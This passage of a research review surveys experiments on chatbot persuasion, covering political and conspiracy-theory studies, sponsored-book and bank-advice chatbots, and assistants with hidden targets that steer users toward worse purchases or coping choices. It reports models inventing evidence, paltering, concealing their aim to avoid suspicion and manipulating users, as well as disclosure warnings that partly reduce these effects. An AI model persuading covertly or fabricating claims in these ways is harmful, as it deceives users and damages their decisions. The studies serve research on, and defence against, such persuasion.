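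The result fits Cain's two explanations, that advisers expect estimators to discount their advice and that a warning makes advisers feel free to exaggerate. But these advisers were strangers who met the estimators once, had no reputation to protect and faced no rival adviser, so a bank or a doctor might behave better. The estimators also could not know how much a typical conflicted adviser exaggerates. With practice and feedback, people might learn to subtract the right amount.

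Something similar could happen with chatbots, even if a language model does not feel licensed by a disclosure. The company that writes its instructions could decide that the chatbot should push harder because users will now be on their guard. An experiment that gives the same instructions to chatbots with and without a label would miss this, because it rules out the reaction to disclosure that did the harm in the coin experiment.

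### When disclosure worked

Disclosure worked best when people noticed it, received it before the message and learned something new from it. The evidence for noticing is the most direct, because Wojdynski and Evans, and Nassetta and Gross, both varied the label itself. Combining the forewarning and advertising results gives a rough estimate of how much noticing matters. If a warning reduces persuasion by 0.38 SD among people who notice it, but only 17% of the audience does, the average reduction across the whole audience is about 0.06 SD.

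The evidence for disclosing beforehand comes from comparisons both within and between studies, and a late disclosure still does some good at first. Of the three factors, the importance of new information is the least well tested. It could explain why naming RT's funder had so little effect in Carter and Carter's study, but there are other possible explanations. If new information does matter, disclosing intent helps most when an assistant's aim is hidden, because users then know least about it. Companies that hide an assistant's aim are also the least likely to volunteer a prominent notice before the conversation starts.

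## Experiments on how far chatbots move people by arguing at length

Most of the experiments on labels and warnings gave people a fixed text to read, whereas a chatbot can keep arguing, answer objections and bring up new evidence. To measure how far this moves people, researchers ask them for their opinion on an issue, have them talk with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then ask again.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

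Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, testing 19 language models on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, but it varied widely between versions of the chatbot.

Some of these differences came from post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For openly available models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It also made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little computing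 power could run an effective campaign. Commercial models, which their makers had already trained heavily, gained only about 0.6 points.

Model size mattered less. Ten times as much computing power in training predicted a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Personalisation mattered least, adding 0.4 points on average when the model was given a user's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes details such as age and party. An open campaign therefore loses little by not collecting data on the people it talks to.

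Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. A chatbot told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the user's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. The researchers explain these differences by information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot, and for 75% among commercial models.

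This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and instructions to use evidence may change other things about a reply. They also don't help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instructions to four models arguing with Americans and found no overall benefit. The instructions made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, cutting its effect from 17 to 13 percentage points.

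Facts also seem to persuade people more in a conversation than on a page. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested chatbots that argued against new conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat and by about 6 points compared with a written list of information, so the list alone lowered it by only about 1 point. A chatbot can choose facts that answer what the person has just said, even without any personal data.

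### Debaters, canvassers and a chatbot slowed to human speed

A stricter test of the information explanation came in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that set AI models against 56 debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion about 13 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral topic did.

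| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | Unrestricted AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 | 4.2 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

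The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the restriction, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. But it does show that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write, and a chatbot with a hidden aim has to give up that advantage.

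The contest favored the AI in some ways. Canvassers normally work face to face, and the debaters could neither paste in prepared text nor type while waiting for a reply. Allowing them to paste might have narrowed the gap.

In the last experiment, the AI and canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Because people gave up real money, the result is harder to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers than a changed rating would be, but the sums were very small.

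Most of the change in opinion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debating experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign seeking votes would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the election.

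### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about well-known politicians might be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants named the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, explained why, and exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that favoured one of the two main candidates.

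In the United States, support for a candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when the AI had argued for that candidate than when it had argued for the opponent. The difference was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These figures measure the gap between AIs arguing for opposing sides, so they overstate the effect of either one alone. In the United States, the AI that favoured Kamala Harris raised her support by 2.1 points over the course of the conversation, and the AI that favoured Donald Trump raised his by 1.4.

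The American AI also had instructions to give the other candidate's supporters reasons not to vote. This had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to vote, although many had already put their chances at 100%.

The experiments also tested what happens when an AI has to argue without facts. In Canada, the AI that supported Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. Using facts made no clear difference to vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Facts therefore seem to help a chatbot argue for a candidate too, but less consistently than in the policy experiments.

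Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with advertisements that campaigns already use. A 30- to 60-second video raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3. The video raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 5.9 points, and the chatbots raised it by 13.6. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers substituted an adjusted result from an earlier study.

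A conversation also takes far more effort than watching an advertisement. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, while a video advertisement can reach someone who is waiting to watch something else.

### The cost in accuracy

Giving people more facts might leave them better informed, but only if the facts are right. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. However, the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

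| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling March 2025 GPT-4o to use information | More persuasive | 62% of claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions |
| Using March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points more | About 13 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 points more | About 2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |

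The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The inaccuracies may be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

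People are poor at spotting the errors. In the debating experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims also made people feel they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. Telling users which view a chatbot is promoting might make them more cautious about everything it says, but it wouldn't help them identify the false parts.

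Errors may also favour one side. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), a press release about Lin and colleagues' work, reports that in all three countries the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported right-wing candidates. It did so despite instructions to stick to facts, so a campaign can mislead voters without intending to.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

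Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether truth gives a persuader an advantage than political questions, which often have good evidence on both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated about 91% of the chosen theories as false. In all but one version of the experiment, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

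| AI model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

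On average, models that were allowed to lie promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. With GPT-4o, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them, and they trusted AI more afterward.

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Its maker's safeguards were therefore effective, unlike those of the other companies.

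The instruction to be truthful cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds without noticeably weakening the arguments against conspiracy theories. In about 15% of conversations, the AI told to be truthful did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, it still increased belief, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Fact-checking each claim would not catch it, just as it would not catch the assistant that cites only the favourable studies of rent caps.

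These results seem to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication added nothing. A likely explanation is that a chatbot arguing about tax policy can find plenty of true claims for either side, whereas few true claims support the idea that the moon landings were faked. If so, a rule requiring truthfulness would restrain campaigns for false beliefs much more than ordinary political campaigns.

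After the conversation, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Because the correction rebutted the claims as well as discrediting the source, its effect may last longer than that of the disclaimers in the sleeper-effect studies. But people gave their final rating immediately afterwards, which is when those disclaimers also worked best.

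The correction would also be hard to repeat outside an experiment. It came within minutes, and the second AI had access to the whole conversation and the first AI's secret instructions.

People were also more careful about what they would repeat in public. In the final experiment, they wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a conspiracy theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, an increase that could be due to chance. False beliefs from chatbots may therefore spread less between people than the changes in private belief suggest.

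### What participants knew about the aim

None of these experiments shows how well a chatbot persuades people who have been told its purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues' consent form mentioned that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. Costello and colleagues did not hide the AI's identity, and they warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate. However, they revealed the deception only afterwards.

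Lin and colleagues told American participants that the AI was neutral and that the study's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They waited until the end to disclose that the AI had been instructed to persuade. Nature Asia reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the researchers' own description of their procedure is better evidence, at least for the American experiment.

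People could still work out the chatbots' aim from the conversation. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the chatbots followed their instructions to persuade in every conversation, so their arguments all favoured one side. But people can notice which side a chatbot favours without realising that it is campaigning for that side. When Costello and colleagues asked people to rate the AI from "unbiased" to "biased", the average rating was close to the middle, even for an AI that had invented evidence for one side.

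The effects in these studies therefore probably mix overt and covert persuasion. To separate the two, researchers have to vary what users know while keeping the chatbot the same, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

### Whether people would choose these conversations

Researchers paid the participants and chose the topic, or at least the kind of topic. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, yet stayed for an average of seven. This suggests people don't mind arguing with a chatbot once they have started, but we can infer little from it about whether they would start, because everyone in the sample had already set aside time for a paid survey.

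A referee made a related objection in the published peer review of Lin and colleagues' paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). People who agree to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than those who would refuse. If so, the experiments overstate both the effect on the wider public and the number of people a campaign could reach.

Suppose a party invites a million voters to talk to its chatbot and 2% accept. If the chatbot moves those 20,000 people by the full 13 points, average opinion among the million moves by 0.26 points. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many of those who accepted would be supporters with less room to move. To estimate it, researchers would have to offer the chatbot without paying people to use it, count how many start and finish a conversation, and measure opinion among everyone they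 invited.

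## Experiments that tell users what a chatbot is or what it wants

The easiest fact to disclose about a chatbot is that it is an AI, but most experiments suggest that knowing this does not make people harder to persuade.

### Learning that the persuader is an AI

Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling AI-written political messages as such did not make them less persuasive. Many readers learned from the label that an AI had written the message, but this probably didn't reduce its persuasiveness because the label doesn't reveal anybody's motive.

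A label might matter more in a conversation, where people can answer back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Boissin and colleagues (2025), in which an AI was about equally persuasive whether people believed it was an AI or a human. But in *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than people who thought they were talking to another participant. They discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's view.

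Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. Warnings in the forewarning experiments seemed to work by making people think of objections. An AI label may instead discourage objections, which could make a chatbot more persuasive to people who would otherwise have taken it for a person.

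The two results may differ because their topics do. Evidence can settle much about a conspiracy theory but little about the best time to exercise, so arguing back may be people's main defence on questions of taste. This explanation is untested, and it matters little for an ordinary chatbot because nearly all users recognise one without a label.

### A card that quotes the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared identity disclosure directly with intent disclosure in July 2026. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rate it again. The chatbot always argued for the policy, using the fact-based instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It had no information about what each person had read, so it could not push harder in response to a warning, as the advisers in the coin experiment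 did.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in a group that saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot. After adjusting for people's initial ratings, the researchers estimated the label's effect at less than 0.1 of a point, with a 90% range of about 2 points in either direction. People had noticed the label, since 98% remembered it. But 29% of those who had seen no label also said they remembered one, which suggests that the label matched what people already assumed.

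The third group's card had the same badge and statement, followed by a highlighted warning: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It then gave three further pieces of information:

- the policy that the chatbot would promote
- its orders not to reveal during the conversation that it was trying to persuade
- the wording of the instructions that set this goal

People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner above and below the chat window repeated the warning throughout. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The 95% range for the reduction is 4.4 to 9.2 points.

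Only 79% of this group remembered the disclosure. The researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points (about 0.32 SD) among those who did. That is close to the 0.38 SD that Wood and Quinn found for warnings before fixed messages, so a warning may work nearly as well against a chatbot that can answer objections.

Warned participants wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they did not protect themselves by leaving early. They were also more likely to disagree openly with the chatbot at least once (15.5% compared with 7.1%). This fits the idea that disclosure works by prompting people to argue back.

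The disclosure did not help people separate true claims from false ones. An automated fact-check rated 96% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so most of the claims people discounted were true. Discounting them may still have been sensible, because true claims can give a one-sided picture.

The experiment cannot show which part of the card mattered. People may have reacted less to the chatbot's aim than to its orders to conceal that aim, which look dishonest. A party that runs an openly partisan chatbot could truthfully use a milder card, which might work less well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used only one model and chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. They warn that people may grow used to such notices, and that a notice is only as accurate as the information the chatbot's operator supplies.

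### What disclosure costs the campaign

The card also damaged the campaign's reputation. All participants learned that the chatbot was working for a campaign promoting the policy. On seven-point scales, people who read the instructions rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label did, and they supported penalties against the campaign 0.35 points more strongly. They also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100. The AI label alone did not have these effects.

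*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people do object to AI campaigners when the alternative is a human. The researchers asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue they cared about, then described a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The campaign used either a human or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform people or to persuade them. Using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and aiming to persuade worsened it by about 0.4. Aiming to persuade increased people's sense that the campaign threatened their freedom to decide much more than using AI did.

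The two studies are compatible, because nearly everyone in the live experiment knew they were talking to an AI, with or without the label. Such a label can therefore reduce goodwill toward a campaign if people would otherwise have expected a human, even if it leaves the chatbot's arguments just as persuasive.

Disclosure might also reduce reach by putting people off starting a conversation, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found little sign of this. Using AI made no measurable difference to people's stated willingness to take part. A stated aim to persuade lowered it by only about 0.2 of a point, and this result was clear only in Britain. But people also said they would be more inclined to avoid such campaigns in future, and nobody in the study had to talk to anyone, so a test with real invitations could give a different result.

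### Warnings that do not reveal a particular aim

Someone other than the chatbot's operator can also issue a warning. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with the consensus among academic economists. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alongside a politician from that party. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it had a political bias.

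This warning described a bias in the model, whereas the card in the British experiment described an order to persuade. The warning also made people less willing to give up views that most economists reject. A politician could exploit this by telling supporters that an honest assistant is biased against them. As in the earlier adviser example, they would then trust the assistant less than it deserves.

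*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies of a more neutral warning, with 3,208 participants in total. Some participants read that AI chatbots can be persuasive and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Both groups then discussed politics with a chatbot that argued against their initial view, unless that view was close to the middle of the scale. Those who had read the warning were less persuaded. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, so some views would have shifted without any argument. But this should affect both groups equally, so the comparison is still sound.

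A general warning is attractive because a school or an election authority could give it to everyone, without relying on the company that runs the chatbot for an honest disclosure. But these chatbots argued a political case throughout the conversation, so people had something obvious to be wary of. The same warning may help much less when an assistant makes one slanted remark in an answer about moving house.

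Longer training can help too, although the reason is unclear. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The exercise made them less susceptible to AI persuasion across several realistic scenarios and raised their scores for AI literacy (understanding of how AI works). But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, and the exercise did not change participants' trust in AI. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by putting people on their guard shortly before the test.

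### A chatbot that sells books

Disclosure had a much smaller effect in a shopping experiment. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

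Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books first. The others used one of four versions of a chatbot, which ran on five leading models. The first version also placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second was told to push the sponsored books as hard as it could and never to mention the sponsorship or its own aim. The third also pushed the sponsored books, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some books, and each sponsored book was labeled "Sponsored". The fourth was told to push the sponsored books and avoid arousing suspicion.

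| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without arousing suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

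Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate ranges from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so disclosure may have had a moderate effect that the experiment missed. The researchers ran the labelled version in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

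The average also combines different results for different models. With disclosure, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by between 3 and 14 percentage points for four of the models, but rose by 12 points for GPT-5.2. Each figure compares two groups of only about 80 people, so GPT-5.2's different result may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 may instead have persuaded less forcefully when it was instructed to deceive people. The labelled version dropped that instruction, so it changed what the model was told to do as well as what users knew.

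#### What hiding the aim cost

Telling the chatbot to avoid suspicion reduced its influence by 20.5 points, far more than telling users the truth did. With this instruction, the models wrote 29 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, compared with about 67 more without it. They also did less to connect sponsored books to the user's tastes and to cast doubt on the alternatives. This is good evidence for the earlier argument that secrecy limits how persuasive a persuader can be.

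Even so, the cautious chatbot was far more effective than the search page, and hardly any users detected its bias. Of its users, 14.6% said they noticed bias, which was not clearly more than the 10.7% who said so about the neutral chatbot. Some of those reports were probably guesses, since search users who reported bias did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books.

The more forceful chatbot also hid its aim, and more than three-quarters of its users noticed no bias. They had asked it to recommend books, so a long, enthusiastic description didn't look out of place. An argument about rent caps would stand out to someone who had asked for help planning a house move. Covert persuasion may therefore be most powerful when the hidden aim concerns what the user asked about.

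The harm to each shopper was probably small. All the books came from lists of readers' favourites, and the chatbot offered only books that its search had matched to the request. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as confident in their choice as everyone else.

#### What people did after learning the truth

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 with the search page. Among those who had kept a book recommended by the undisclosed, forceful chatbot, about one in six gave it up. Most people therefore did not change their decision, though with only a dollar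 at stake they had little reason to reconsider.

The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. They already knew which books had sponsors, so they must have learned something new from the later explanation. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot was arguing. This would also explain why only 40% of the group said they noticed bias. Alternatively, some people may not have considered promotion biased if the chatbot had openly declared it.

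### A bank that profits from the choice

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a wrong answer, unlike the choice among books, where the sponsored ones were no worse than the others. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then picked one of two providers that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

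Provider A is better for someone investing 50 units at a time. After fees, each payment is worth (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units with A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with B, before the market return, which is the same for both. At 100 units, B is better (91.2 compared with 89.2). Investors could work this out from the fees on the screen, but only 64% of those who received no advice chose the better provider.

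A chatbot secretly instructed to promote the better provider raised that share to 87%, while one instructed to promote the worse provider cut it to 34%. In another version, investors were told that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which provider paid the bonus or how large it was. The results hardly changed, at 90% when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 35% when it promoted the worse one.

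The disclosure was vague enough that investors could have assumed the bank's interests matched their own. Naming the bank may also have made the advice seem more professional, which would hide any loss of trust caused by the bonus. Greubel and colleagues ran the versions one after another, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though adjusting for participants' background and financial knowledge did not change the conclusion.

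People's ability to choose well on their own gave them only limited protection. Among those who had invested at least 67 units, for whom B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice. Fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted A, whether or not they knew of the bank's interest. Some who chose correctly may not have understood the fees and may have just preferred the provider with the lower percentage.

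### Why disclosure worked in one experiment and hardly at all in two

The three experiments differed in what people learned and in what else they could rely on.

| Experiment | What the disclosure revealed | What else people could rely on | Result without and with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, the policy it promoted and wording from its instructions | Their existing opinion of the policy | Support rose by 12.6 and 6.3 points |
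| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Basic details of each book, but no web searches | 61.2% and 55.5% chose a sponsored book |
| Greubel and colleagues | That a bank gained from the choice, but not which choice | Both providers' fees | 65.6% and 64.8% chose the worse provider when the chatbot promoted it |

Chance might account for part of the difference between the book and British experiments. In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. The labels removed about 17% of that increase, though the true reduction could be as large as about 44%. In the British experiment, the disclosure removed about 54% of the chatbot's influence, though the true reduction could be as small as 35%, so the two ranges overlap slightly. In the investment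 experiment, a reduction of more than about a third is unlikely, so the bank's weak disclosure almost certainly did not halve the chatbot's influence.

The timing of the disclosure explains little, because all three studies gave it before people made up their minds.

The content of the disclosure may be a better explanation. A "Sponsored" label gives shoppers reason to be careful about one book, but the chatbot also criticized the others, and conversations with more of this criticism were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. A shopper who discounted the praise for the labelled book might still have believed the criticism of its rivals. The investors knew even less, since nobody told them which recommendation to doubt. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study included a fuller disclosure. The general literacy warning is also some evidence against it, because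 the warning reduced persuasion without revealing which side the chatbot would take.

People may also need another basis for deciding once they stop trusting the chatbot. Someone who distrusts its argument about tax can keep their old opinion, but someone who distrusts its book recommendation still has to pick a book, usually without having read any of them. No study has tested this by giving only some users a second source of information. The investors provide indirect evidence that having other information isn't enough. They could see the fees, yet the disclosure helped those who usually chose well alone no more than it helped the rest. Information probably helps only if people can use it without much effort.

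The way researchers measured persuasion could also matter, because a rating can change by degrees, while a shopper either takes the sponsored book or doesn't. Suppose a shopper would rate all five books 60 out of 100, and the chatbot raises the sponsored one to 72. If a warning halves that gain, the book still comes first at 66, and the shopper still takes it. Disclosure could then weaken the chatbot's influence on opinions of the books without changing many choices. Salvi and colleagues could have checked this by asking people to rate every book they saw.

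Finally, people may object less to selling than to political campaigning. Disclosures and warnings reduced persuasion in the experiments on policy and politics but made little difference in the two on purchases. Shoppers are used to advertisements and may consider them fair and buy anyway, which is consistent with Friestad and Wright's model. But the purchase experiments also used weaker disclosures and measured a different kind of outcome, so the subject matter may not explain the difference. It would help to run a shopping experiment with a card like the British one, telling people that the chatbot had been told to praise the labelled book and play down the rest.

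## Experiments in which the assistant's aim is hidden

In most persuasion experiments so far, a chatbot argued about a policy or a candidate, so people had some chance of working out its purpose. People who ask for help with a purchase, a diagnosis or an essay have less reason to wonder whether the assistant is trying to persuade them. Several research teams have tested what happens when such an assistant has an undisclosed bias towards one outcome.

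### Advisers that promote a worse option

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 233 people to imagine three everyday situations and discuss each with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Some imagined shopping for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes, and others imagined dealing with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

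Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the shopper's needs and budget, and one whose low initial price led to a costly subscription. The worse ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the chatbot was told to serve the user's interests. Another had a hidden target, one of the three worse options. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user ended up choosing the target, 50 for another of the worse options and none for the best one. A third version had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency. All three had a profile of the participant's personality.

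| Chatbot | Moved to a worse purchase | Moved to the best purchase | Moved to a worse way of coping | Moved to the best way of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden target and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the assistant a hidden target roughly doubled the share of harmful moves in the shopping cases and more than tripled it in the emotional ones. The paper gives two figures for worse purchases with the neutral chatbot, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% elsewhere, but the effect is large with either figure.

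A revised version appeared in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), it found that the hidden target multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by five multiplies the chance by less than five. If 20 people in 100 would prefer a worse option anyway, the odds are 1 to 4, and five times those odds is 5 to 4, or about 56 people in 100. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

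The list of tactics made no reliable difference, so Sabour and colleagues conclude that a company doesn't need psychological expertise to manipulate its users. That seems right, although the chatbot without the list was instructed to consider the vulnerabilities that went with each user's personality. The chatbots were also free to mislead, and the one with the list invented information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases.

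Real shoppers would probably be harder to influence. The products had no brand names, and the participants were choosing for an imaginary shopper and faced no consequences for a bad choice. But they could see that shopper's budget and a description of each option, so they had some means of catching bad advice.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much real money to donate after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, yet donations were about the same in all three groups. This doesn't contradict Sabour and colleagues, because the study tested ordinary advice. The chatbot's influence could also have cancelled out if it urged some people to give more and others to give less. Still, the study shows that people can find an adviser convincing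 without acting differently, so stated preferences should be interpreted with caution.

### Doctors with a saboteur for an assistant

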